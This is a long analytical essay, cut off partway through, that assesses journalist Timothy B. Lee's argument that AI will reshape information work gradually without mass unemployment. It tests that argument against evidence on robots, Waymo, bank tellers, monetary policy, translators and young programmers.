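# Timothy B. Lee on AI, jobs and economic growth

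## Lee's central claim: AI will change information work more than physical work

Timothy B. Lee is an American journalist who writes Understanding AI, a newsletter about how artificial intelligence works and how it affects the economy. According to *About Me*, he began his career at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, then took a master's degree in computer science and reported for Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox. Lee writes in *About Timothy B. Lee* that self-driving cars and image recognition had improved faster than he expected, but that neither surprised him as much as ChatGPT did when he first tried it in December 2022. He launched the newsletter a few months later, and by May 2026 it had more than 390,000 subscribers. Throughout that time he has held that AI will change office work a great deal and the rest of the economy gradually, without mass unemployment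 or explosive growth.

Mass unemployment means a large, lasting fall in the share of people who can find work. Job losses in a single occupation don't qualify. If half of all telemarketers lose their jobs and most of them find others, total employment barely changes. Explosive growth means economic growth of around 30% a year, roughly ten times faster than rich countries have experienced. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee put US growth over the previous decade at between 1.4% and 3.4% a year, excluding the rebound from the pandemic. He noted that a forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, had suggested that rates could eventually reach 50%.

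Productivity, which links the two, is output per hour of work. A bakery whose staff bake twice as many loaves in the same hours has doubled its productivity. Whether the owner keeps all the bakers depends on how many loaves people want to buy. A technology that makes workers far more productive therefore only sometimes puts them out of work.

Most of the public and some of the people who build AI disagree with Lee's view. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. It also cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and expects up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear within five years.

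### The comparison with software

Lee (2023), in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, began with a forecast that was then twelve years old. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2011 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that software would transform every industry.
2. Computers and smartphones did spread everywhere, yet health care, education, housing and transport changed only modestly.
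3. They changed so little because they deal with the physical world, whose complexity Silicon Valley tends to underestimate.
4. Most of the US economy is like this. It delivers physical goods and services such as homes, cars, restaurant meals and haircuts.
5. AI will run into the same obstacles that earlier software did.

Lee concludes that AI, like the internet, will mainly affect information work, meaning jobs such as writing, programming or analysis whose materials and products can all be handled on a computer. He expects people to still have plenty to do in other kinds of work.

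Lee supports his claim about where AI's effects will fall better than his claim about unemployment. He doesn't say what share of jobs consists of information work, and even a minority of the workforce is a lot of people. If AI displaced most information workers and nobody else hired them, there would be mass unemployment even if every plumber and barista kept working. Lee therefore needs a further argument that displaced workers will find other jobs. He bases it on customers' taste for human service and the Federal Reserve's power to support spending.

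Lee bases his argument that software fell short partly on a survey of startups. He and Connor Leech, who runs the job-search site Employbl, listed the successful internet companies of the period since 2009 and looked at what each had done to older industries. Social networks and messaging apps such as Instagram and Slack had entered fields that technology companies already dominated. Stripe and Venmo had put modern interfaces on traditional financial services, while the cryptocurrency firms that hoped to make banks irrelevant had struggled.

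That left the "sharing economy" companies, which used software to sell rides, rooms and office space and fitted Andreessen's forecast best. Their record was poor. WeWork failed to disrupt commercial property. Shares in Bird, a scooter-rental company, had lost 97% of their value less than two years after it went public. Airbnb (founded in 2008, which just misses the cut-off) and Uber had become large businesses that looked likely to last. But Airbnb had only a modest share of the lodging industry, and Lee, who had driven for Lyft for a week to write about it, considered ride-hailing a marginal improvement on taxis.

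The survey is decent evidence that few new companies took over old industries. It is weaker evidence about how much those industries changed, because established companies buy software too. A hospital chain that rebuilt its operations around computers would never appear on a list of startups. Lee also tends to judge change from the customer's side, but the worker's experience is what matters for a question about jobs. Uber may have altered the cab driver's whole trade even if passengers find it much like a cab.

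Lee also cites economic growth as evidence. He writes that real GDP per person (a country's total output, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population) rose more in the United States between 1962 and 1992 than between 1992 and 2022, when the internet spread. He gives no figures. Even if the comparison is right, it can't measure the internet's contribution, because growth depends on many other things and might have been slower still without the internet. But it does count against the assumption that a technology everybody uses must speed up growth.

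The economic historian Brad DeLong of the University of California, Berkeley, recommended the essay in 2026 in a note that now appears at the top of Lee's page. He extended the comparison back to the steam engine and the cotton mill. People thought those machines would eat the world, DeLong writes, but each "ate a slice, an important slice, a consequential slice". He expects the same of AI, with knowledge workers affected this time.

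Matthew Yglesias, who debated Lee on a podcast, distrusts this kind of reasoning. In his newsletter, Slow Boring, he complains that economists rely too much on 250 years of industrial history and too little on the rest of the human past. DeLong's examples are open to that complaint. The steam engine replaced muscle, but people were still better than any machine at thinking, so workers could move into other work. Lee knows this argument and presents it fairly in his essay: if machines have already taken over much of the physical work and AI now takes over the mental work, the average person may no longer be better than a machine at anything. He replies that machines have not taken over the physical work.

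That reply is important because the software of the 2010s only organised physical work. Uber's app matched a passenger with a driver, and then a person drove the car, whereas AI might do the driving. Uber's modest record is therefore weak evidence about a machine that can do the job itself, and premise 5 depends on the state of robotics.

### Plumbers and robots

Lee gives the example of a plumber, who has to get in and out of a car, climb stairs and ladders, carry heavy objects and do delicate work with their fingers. Even an AI that understood plumbing perfectly would still need a body that could do all this, and in 2023 Lee doubted that anyone could build one.

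Lee pointed to a 2015 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which humanoid robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and cut a hole in a wall with a drill. Many of the robots fell over, and the ones that succeeded were far slower than a person. A team of researchers also did extensive maintenance on each robot between trials. Preparing such a robot to fix a pipe would therefore have taken much more human labour than sending a plumber. By 2023 Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot could pick up heavy objects, but its claws crushed them. Lee knew of no company that had shipped a general-purpose household humanoid, and he thought that even a successful design would need many years of manufacturing before it affected the labour market.

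The contest was eleven years ago, and companies now ship humanoid robots. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year to that point, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Nobody has an exact number, and estimates for the first half of the year vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. By Counterpoint's count, shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year.

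How buyers use humanoid robots matters more here than how many they buy. A Chinese trade report by 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments for the first half of 2026. Entertainment, education, research and the collection of training data accounted for more than 60%, and retail and guiding visitors for another 19%. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months. Some of these do real production work, for instance on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, but 4,000 is tiny compared with any large country's workforce.

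Robots' abilities remain narrow. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the most advanced systems learn from human demonstrations and can perform complex tasks they have encountered before, but are very likely to fail at anything else. One model from the startup Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task, which the company presents as a sign that its robots can combine old skills in new ways. Plumbers need that ability because they face unfamiliar arrangements of pipes most days.

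Public demonstrations are a bad guide to what robots can do. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) points out that a person out of view is often operating the robot by remote control. It also identifies high cost as an obstacle for Agility Robotics, one of the leading American robot makers. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) adds that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Newman, who has contributed a forecast to Lee's newsletter, thinks that physical AI has mostly not left the test facility. He also reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles believe capable robots are coming soon and will then build more of themselves.

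Lee was right about humanoid robots for the three and a half years after his essay, but that is a short time to test a claim about the long run. If the robots become useful, shipments that quadruple annually won't stay small for long.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is physical work too, and companies have already automated some of it. Lee has followed self-driving cars closely, especially Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

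For several years, Waymo's slow expansion fitted Lee's thesis. The company began its first fully driverless service in 2020 and, as Lee notes, did not expand commercial service to a second city, San Francisco, until 2023. The early cars were extremely cautious and relied heavily on remote human help, which made rapid expansion impractical.

Waymo's growth then sped up. Lee (2024), in *Waymo is growing exponentially*, recorded a rise from 10,000 paid trips a week to 100,000 in a single year and wrote that the company's problems were increasingly economic and logistical. In 2026 the figure passed 500,000, according to Sherwood News. Waymo aims to reach a million by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). By October it was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase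 Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. It had roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wanted five times as many within 14 months, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

Growth has been less steady than those totals suggest. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year before. But rides in the third quarter fell 3% from the second, after Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

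Robots now need far fewer people per machine than in the DARPA contest, where each robot needed a team. Early in 2026, Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reported that 70 people oversee the fleet of 3,000 vehicles at any moment. That is one person for every 43 cars, not counting those who clean, charge and repair them. Lee's 2023 point that a robot could require more labour than it saved no longer applies to taxis.

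Robotaxis have taken a visible share of the market in the cities where Waymo has operated longest. The data firm YipitData estimated that they accounted for 15% of the value of ride-hailing orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

The effect on drivers is less clear. In five metropolitan areas with robotaxis, drivers completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, according to data Quartz reported from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. But Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* finds that bonus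 pay per trip rose 186% over two years in robotaxi cities, compared with 41% nationwide. Gridwise cautions that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those markets. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. Lee had predicted that robots would create such jobs, though one person can presumably look after several cars.

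Waymo supports what Lee says about delay but complicates his distinction between information work and physical work. Driving is a large physical occupation, and AI now does the job itself. Its driverless service has grown from a curiosity to about a seventh of the market in some big cities. Lee could fairly answer that driving was an unusually easy case. Generations of engineers had already made cars cheap and reliable, so Waymo had to supply the sensors and the judgement. No comparable machine exists to do a plumber's physical work. But that answer would draw a new line among physical jobs. Those most open to automation would be the ones in which a person already operates a machine, such as a truck, forklift or tractor, and the safest would be those that people do by hand in places no one designed for robots.

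## Why Lee expects enough work to remain: exposure, human contact, demand and economic policy

Lee has four reasons to think that office workers, and any taxi drivers, who lose their jobs to AI will find other work. Rankings of the jobs most exposed to AI don't predict which jobs will disappear. Customers often prefer to deal with a person. When machines take over part of a job, demand for the rest can grow. And the total number of jobs depends on how much people spend, which governments and central banks can influence.

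### Exposure is not replacement

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, ranked hundreds of occupations by exposure, a score for how far AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. They started from a US Department of Labor database that describes every occupation as a mixture of the same 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. A crowd-sourced survey gave them a rating of how closely each ability relates to language modelling. They then took a weighted average for each occupation:

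exposure = sum of (relatedness × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

The sums cover the 52 abilities, and prevalence and importance measure how much the occupation relies on each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, there were only two abilities: speaking, with a relatedness of 0.9, and a steady hand, with 0.1. A telemarketer whose job was nine-tenths speaking would score 0.82, while a plumber whose job was three-tenths speaking would score 0.34.

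Telemarketers ranked first, and 14 of the next 19 places went to kinds of college teacher, led by those who teach English, foreign languages and history. Judges came 17th and clinical, counselling and school psychologists 20th. The researchers also found that, across 708 occupations, better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. Lee infers that AI may narrow the pay gap between graduates and everyone else, which widened in the late 20th century.

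Lee describes the method as an estimate of how well AI could perform each ability, but the formula contains no measure of performance. A telemarketer would get the same score however capable the language model was. The ranking therefore identifies the jobs that depend most on language, but it can't be used to predict when software will be good enough to do them. Felten and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They chose the word "exposure" to leave open whether AI replaces workers or helps them. They write that a telemarketer might receive live prompts from a language model or might lose the job to one.

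Lee thinks three of the high-scoring jobs show the limits of the ranking. He expects people to want human judges, however well a machine interprets the law, because they trust rulings from someone whose reasoning they can follow and who seems to share their values. Many patients will prefer to talk to a psychologist face to face. Students work harder when a professor will be disappointed if they don't, as many found when the pandemic moved their classes to Zoom.

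Lee's doubts about these three well-chosen jobs are sensible, but people who insist on a human judge may not care who does the judge's research. Judicial law clerks ranked tenth in an earlier version of the ranking, which covered ten kinds of AI. A court could keep every judge and employ half as many clerks. Lee doesn't raise similar doubts about telemarketers, and he accepts that software may completely replace a few categories of worker.

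High exposure hasn't yet led to a visible fall in total employment. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is much gloomier about office jobs.

### What people will pay a person to do

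Lee doubts that AI will replace judges, psychologists and professors, because people want a human being in those jobs. He thinks this preference would protect a lot of work even if there were millions of robots with the physical skills of a person. The extra that customers pay for service from a person is called the human-contact premium.

The clearest examples of people preferring human contact are in care. Lee wouldn't leave his two-year-old with a robot babysitter, even one that was provably as safe as a human, and he expects most people to feel the same about nurses and carers for the elderly. He also sees this preference where nobody's welfare is at stake. Starbucks already has machines that grind the beans and make coffee as good as a barista's, and a robot arm could hand over the cup. Yet in 2012 the company told baristas to stop making several drinks at once, because customers complained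 that the process had become mechanical. *A lot of jobs aren't in danger from AI* (Lee, 2023) gives the example of his new personal trainer, whose information he could have got far more cheaply from a book or an app.

In *What will be scarce?*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas writes that Starbucks later tried running its shops with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Imas also explains why such jobs should multiply, which Lee's examples don't. He argues that as AI makes standard goods cheaper, people's incomes stretch further. As people become richer, they spend a growing share of their money on things such as restaurant meals, teaching and therapy, where the person providing the service is part of what they are buying. Jobs then shift to what Imas calls the relational sector.

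Rising incomes have moved workers between sectors before. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because people can only eat so much and spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such historical shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in prices. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but that the gap is much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

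His experimental evidence is less relevant. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, and found that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated one by 21%. That is interesting for the art market, but few people need everyday purchases such as a latte to be unique.

Philip Trammell, another economist, makes a more serious objection in a comment on the essay. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then. By Imas's logic, we should now spend heavily on human performers, but their share of spending is close to zero because people kept inventing other things to buy. What billionaires enjoy today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once AI has made them rich and created many new products. Imas partly meets this objection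 by allowing that workers' share of total income may fall and arguing only that it will remain substantial. He also thinks his argument works best for rich countries, and worries about poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods.

Yglesias objects more bluntly that Lee and Jerusalem Demsas, his co-host on the podcast The Argument, overrate people. The two hosts debated the subject with Lee in July 2026, in *Why AI might not replace us after all*, and Demsas mostly took Lee's side. The human touch can be great, Yglesias writes in Slow Boring, but "lots of people are mediocre and half of them are below average". He argues that nobody would pay to watch a robot instead of the footballer Lionel Messi, but hardly anyone is as talented as Messi, and few people have jobs where the rules forbid using a machine.

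Imas often hears a version of this objection, that not everyone can be an artist, and replies that nobody needs to be Picasso. Customers only have to feel that someone made the thing for them. That seems right for babysitting, where Lee would prefer an ordinary person to a robot. But many office workers never meet a customer, and the argument seems wrong for work like insurance claims, where customers want the correct answer quickly and would rather get it from a machine than from a mediocre clerk.

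So the premium is least helpful to the information workers whose jobs Lee expects AI to change most. It may create other jobs for them, but an insurance analyst who becomes a barista would probably earn less.

Lee worries about a possible consequence, a two-tier health system in which affluent patients talk to a doctor whenever they like while poorer ones have to start with a chatbot. The same could happen wherever human attention is a luxury, and it would limit the number of jobs as well as the quality of the service. People who have lost their income can't pay extra for a human doctor, so the number of doctors, tutors and trainers who find work depends on how many customers still have money.

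### Bank tellers before and after 2010

Lee and Demsas stress that most jobs consist of several tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends more time on the others. If the machine also makes the product cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment holds steady or grows.

Lee's example is the bank teller. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but the number of tellers changed little between 1980 and 2010. The economist James Bessen (2015) explains why in *Toil and Technology*. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Together, these changes imply about 7% fewer urban tellers, compared with 35% fewer if the number of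 branches had stayed the same.

Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them financial products. Tasks that a machine can't do often become more valuable once it has taken over the rest.

The more labour a machine saves, the more demand has to grow to preserve jobs. Power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, so weavers could keep their jobs only if people bought about fifty times as much cloth. Bessen reports that factory weaving jobs increased. Farming jobs declined because demand for food didn't grow enough to offset the labour saved.

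Teller employment eventually fell, as farm employment had. The US had 560,000 tellers in 2010, according to an old edition of the government's careers guide, *Tellers*. The current edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, puts the number at 339,200 in 2025, a fall of 39%, and projects another 13% fall by 2035. The number of full-time tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 332,000 in 2010, then fell quickly to 235,000 by 2016, according to FRED's *Employed full time*. The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed.

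Lee's statement about 1980 to 2010 is accurate, but he was writing in 2023, and the figures from soon after 2010 weaken his example. Cash machines took over one of the things that people did at a branch. Online banking, especially depositing cheques by photographing them, removed the reason to go there. Once customers stopped coming, making branches cheaper to run no longer saved anyone's job. AI could affect an occupation in either way. It resembles the cash machine if it drafts documents for a lawyer, and online banking if clients take their questions straight to a chatbot.

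No one can be very confident of telling the two apart in advance. In 2010, government forecasters expected teller employment to grow 1% over the following decade.

Automation can raise or lower pay in the jobs that remain. Imas describes a framework from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect depends on which tasks the machine removes. Accounting software took over bookkeeping clerks' simple tasks. The remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose and fewer people qualified. Inventory systems took over warehouse workers' difficult tasks, which opened the job to more people and lowered its pay.

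Still, the loss of 220,000 teller jobs in 15 years was barely noticeable in national employment. Lee thinks this is because of how governments and central banks manage the economy.

### Spending and the total number of jobs

The argument about spending is the most general of the four, because it doesn't depend on the fate of any particular job. It has these steps:

1. AI replaces some workers and allows the economy to produce more.
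2. Displaced workers compete for jobs and goods cost less to make, which pushes wages and prices down.
3. With inflation low, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can cut interest rates, and Congress can raise spending or cut taxes.
4. Households and businesses borrow and spend more.
5. Businesses hire people to meet the extra demand, so the total number of jobs need not fall.

Lee thinks most people who forecast mass unemployment skip the third step. In 2024 he wrote on X that he wished more economists would join the discussion of superintelligence. His main example was predictions of mass unemployment that ignore how high productivity would affect "fiscal and monetary policy". The economist Will Rinehart responded to Lee's request in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (2024).

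Some of the best evidence for Lee comes from his opponent. In *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, Yglesias (2025) recalls the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, when the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell to just under 75% and had reached only 77.1% four years later. Many people blamed automation, and Barack Obama mentioned cash machines and airport kiosks. Yglesias argued in 2015 that the real problem was too little spending, because policymakers were too afraid of inflation to provide more stimulus. The share reached 80.6% by January 2020, collapsed in the pandemic, and recovered to 80.9% by June 2023 after a much more generous policy response. Banks were reducing their number of tellers through most of this period. Lee uses the same episode in his essay, and adds that Congress and the Fed provided too much stimulus and caused inflation.

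The economists Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf have since set out the argument in a formal model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026). In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save part of their income. AI increases the share of tasks that firms can automate, and workers receive a share of national income equal to the share of tasks left to them. If AI raised the automated share from 40% to 50%, the workers' share would fall from 60% to 50%, and the economy would have to grow by a fifth for their total income to stay the same.

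If the authorities do nothing, money moves from people who spend it to people who save it. Firms sell less and cut investment, and unemployment rises even though each worker can produce more. If the central bank does enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom. This supports Lee's complaint about forecasts that ignore economic policy, since policy determines which of the two results occurs.

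But Fornaro and Wolf disagree with Lee's second step. They find that automation raises inflation at first. Firms need fewer workers, so they will keep everyone on only if real wages (what pay will buy) fall. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. The Fed would then have to choose between jobs and stable prices just when Lee expects it to have room to cut rates. Later, weak spending by workers could mean full employment requires an interest rate below zero, which central banks struggle to deliver. Fornaro and Wolf also recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. They don't predict a slump, and their model is too simple to establish that one would happen.

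Wages can also be poor at full employment. In that boom, real wages fall before they recover. Bessen found that in the three decades after the personal computer arrived, technology caused no overall job losses in the occupations that used computers most, but the average worker's wages stagnated. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, agrees with Lee that new jobs elsewhere can outweigh losses in one place if spending holds up, but adds that employers with too much power over wages can use new technology to keep more of the gains. Lee acknowledges that AI would push wages down, and his conclusion concerns only the number of jobs.

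More spending creates jobs only if businesses respond by hiring people, and they will do that only if people can still do something that machines can't do more cheaply. Fornaro and Wolf assume that some tasks always require a person. As those tasks dwindle towards nothing in their model, so does workers' share of income. Rinehart describes similar results by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough but collapse if machines can do everything. Rinehart considers the second case incredibly unlikely. If it did happen, the Fed could still get people to buy more, but automated factories would fill the orders. Lee's spending argument therefore also requires him to show that some work will be left for people, which is why plumbers, baristas and doctors are so important to his argument.

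### Is 250 years of history enough?

Yglesias believes the spending argument was right about the 2010s, but he still takes AI job losses seriously because he thinks economists rely too much on the past 250 years.

Nearly all the evidence for Lee's optimism comes from that period. Weavers tended several looms at once, farm workers moved to factories, and tellers learned to sell loans. As with the steam engine, people kept an advantage at something after each machine arrived. More such examples wouldn't help predict the effects of a machine that left people with no advantage. Steady growth with paid work for most adults is also unusual in human history, so it may depend on conditions that AI could end.

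This is a strong objection to treating the historical record as proof. Lee therefore has to rely on particular claims about what robots can't do and what customers won't accept from them, and those claims could turn out to be false. But the objection isn't evidence that mass unemployment is coming, since the longer human past contains no thinking machines either.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. Lee's answer in the debate was that it is "all about timescales", in the words of The Argument's episode notes. He and Demsas think there is enough time to adapt, but Yglesias thinks they underestimate the pace of change. Yglesias doesn't regard himself as a pessimist, because he would welcome an end to human toil as long as governments prepare for it and everyone shares the benefits.

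How many tellers are laid off depends partly on how fast the occupation shrinks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects banks to fill about 26,800 teller positions a year over the next decade even as the occupation shrinks, because so many tellers retire or move to other work. At that rate of decline, banks can cut teller numbers without dismissing many people. If they had to halve the number of tellers in five years, they would have to stop hiring them and still lay some off.

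## How the argument fares for translators and programmers

In *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, published in Understanding AI in 2023, Lee wrote that automation plays out over decades. He predicted that any job losses in other office occupations would probably come slowly enough for alert workers to adapt. Translators were good people to ask because they had competed with this kind of AI for longer than anyone else. Google first applied the transformer, the type of neural network ChatGPT uses, to translation in 2017. Lee found that six years of competition from it had put few translators out of work.

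As with bank tellers, a slow decline does less harm than a sudden one. Lee writes that if translation jobs disappear over 10 or 20 years, older translators can retire and younger ones can change careers.

### Translators

The translators who kept their traditional work often knew things that weren't in the text. Barbara Leon translates contracts, divorce agreements and other legal documents between English and Spanish. She told Lee that ChatGPT would translate "trust" as *confianza*, the everyday word for trusting someone, but that the legal concept has 20 or 30 possible translations, depending on the document and both countries' laws. Marc Eybert-Guillon's company translates video games, where the text may be a single word on a weapon or a potion. His translators sometimes play an unreleased version of the game to find out what the word refers to.

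Mistakes in legal documents are expensive, so clients pay extra to avoid them, and some courts and government agencies insist on an expert translator's signature. That requirement protects Leon however good the software becomes. Her knowledge of context probably protects her less than it did in 2023, since a client can give a newer model the whole contract.

Customers who cared less about quality moved to hybrid translation, in which a machine writes the first draft and a person corrects it. Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, told Lee that this typically cost about 60% as much as ordinary human translation. Many clients used the savings to have more text translated.

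Suppose a translator used to charge 10 cents a word and translate 500 words an hour, earning $50 an hour. At 6 cents a word, she has to translate 833 words an hour, or 1.67 times as many, to earn the same. If every translator speeds up that much, customers must order 1.67 times as many words, and so spend as much in total as before, or some translators will run out of work.

If she manages only 650 words an hour because the machine's drafts need so much fixing, demand has to grow by just 30% to keep her and her colleagues busy, but she earns only $39 an hour.

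US figures from 2010 to 2021 fit that second case. The number of translators and interpreters rose 19%, from 58,400 to 69,400, while their median income fell 8%, from $60,357 to $55,483 in 2023 dollars. Lee compares this to the effect of smartphones on taxi drivers. Once an app gave directions, knowing the streets was worth little, and many more people, including Lee, could do the job.

The figures since then support his argument less well. The number of jobs reached 78,300 in 2023, according to the trade publication Slator, then fell nearly 6% to 73,900 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The total is still higher than in 2021, and the bureau expects it to grow 2% by 2035. Median pay was $60,170 in May 2025, which after inflation is slightly more than in 2021 but around 5% less than in 2010.

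These statistics probably make translation look healthier than it is. They combine translators with interpreters, many of whom work face to face in hospitals and courts. The pay figures also leave out the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs.

Machine translation may have slowed the growth in translator employment. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Frey, an Oxford professor who studies AI and work, estimates that machine translation prevented about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. The official count rose by about 20,000 over those years, so on his estimate it would otherwise have risen by more than twice as much. Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, although the researchers ran several checks for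 this.

Freelancers have fared much worse. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, one big subtitling agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it replaced translation from scratch with hybrid work. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same, yet one translator in Taiwan says that checking a machine's draft thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating. Many experienced translators refuse the work and less skilled people replace them, as Lee expected. Some companies have started to drop the human check. The decline is also hard to call gradual, since the number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

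*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026), a survey of Quebec's professional association for translators, found that 29% of respondents were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI and another 18% were undecided. Only 197 of the association's roughly 2,750 members answered that question, and those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to reply. Nearly half of the respondents who gave their experience had worked for more than 20 years, so some of the decline could happen through retirement, as Lee hoped. Canada's government has announced that its Translation Bureau, the main employer of Canadian translators, will cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

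Nine years after Google adopted the transformer, there are still plenty of jobs for translators, so Lee's forecast has held up on that measure. But freelancers' rates and orders fell much faster than the number of jobs did.

The Financial Times contrasts translators with experienced programmers, who seem to be doing better. AI took over typing code, which was often the routine part of a programmer's job, and left the design and the decisions. Translators were left with checking after AI took over the thinking about how to convey a meaning. The newspaper adds that much of junior programmers' work was routine.

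### Young programmers

Lee took almost a year to decide how AI was affecting programmers. In *New evidence strongly suggests AI is killing jobs for young programmers* (Lee, 2025), he describes hearing in autumn 2024 that demand for beginners was collapsing. Nicholas Bergson-Shilcock runs the Recurse Center, where programmers improve their skills and meet employers. He told Lee that the job market had been the worst since the center opened in 2011. He mainly blamed higher interest rates for the initial fall in demand, but thought AI had become part of the problem, because startups that might once have hired three to five people were hiring one or two.

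Lee wanted hard data before he published anything. By August 2025 Bergson-Shilcock was reporting a big recovery, and two new studies had found little sign that AI was hurting workers exposed to it. Lee had nearly finished an article arguing that AI was probably not behind recent job losses in programming or other office work when he saw a chart in another study and realised he would have to start again. He considered the chart entirely consistent with blaming AI, though he didn't think it settled the debate.

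The chart came from three Stanford economists, who have since updated their study twice, most recently in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They use anonymous records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data throughout. They divide the workers into six age groups and the occupations into five levels of AI exposure, then track how employment in each combination has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

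By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About a year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) first reported a 13% relative decline and raised it to 16% in November 2025, but they used a more complicated calculation for both figures.

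Some evidence in the same records supports Lee's argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in even the most exposed occupations rose about 4%. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, even as departures became less common.

Gradual decline is still hard on anyone looking for a first job. Lee's reassurance applies to people who already have jobs and can wait for retirement or plan a change. A firm that shrinks by not hiring protects those people, and the losses fall entirely on newcomers, some of whom have just spent four years on a computer science degree. These losses are also easy to miss. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

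### Is AI to blame?

Interest rates are the best-known alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that two papers find hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two events.

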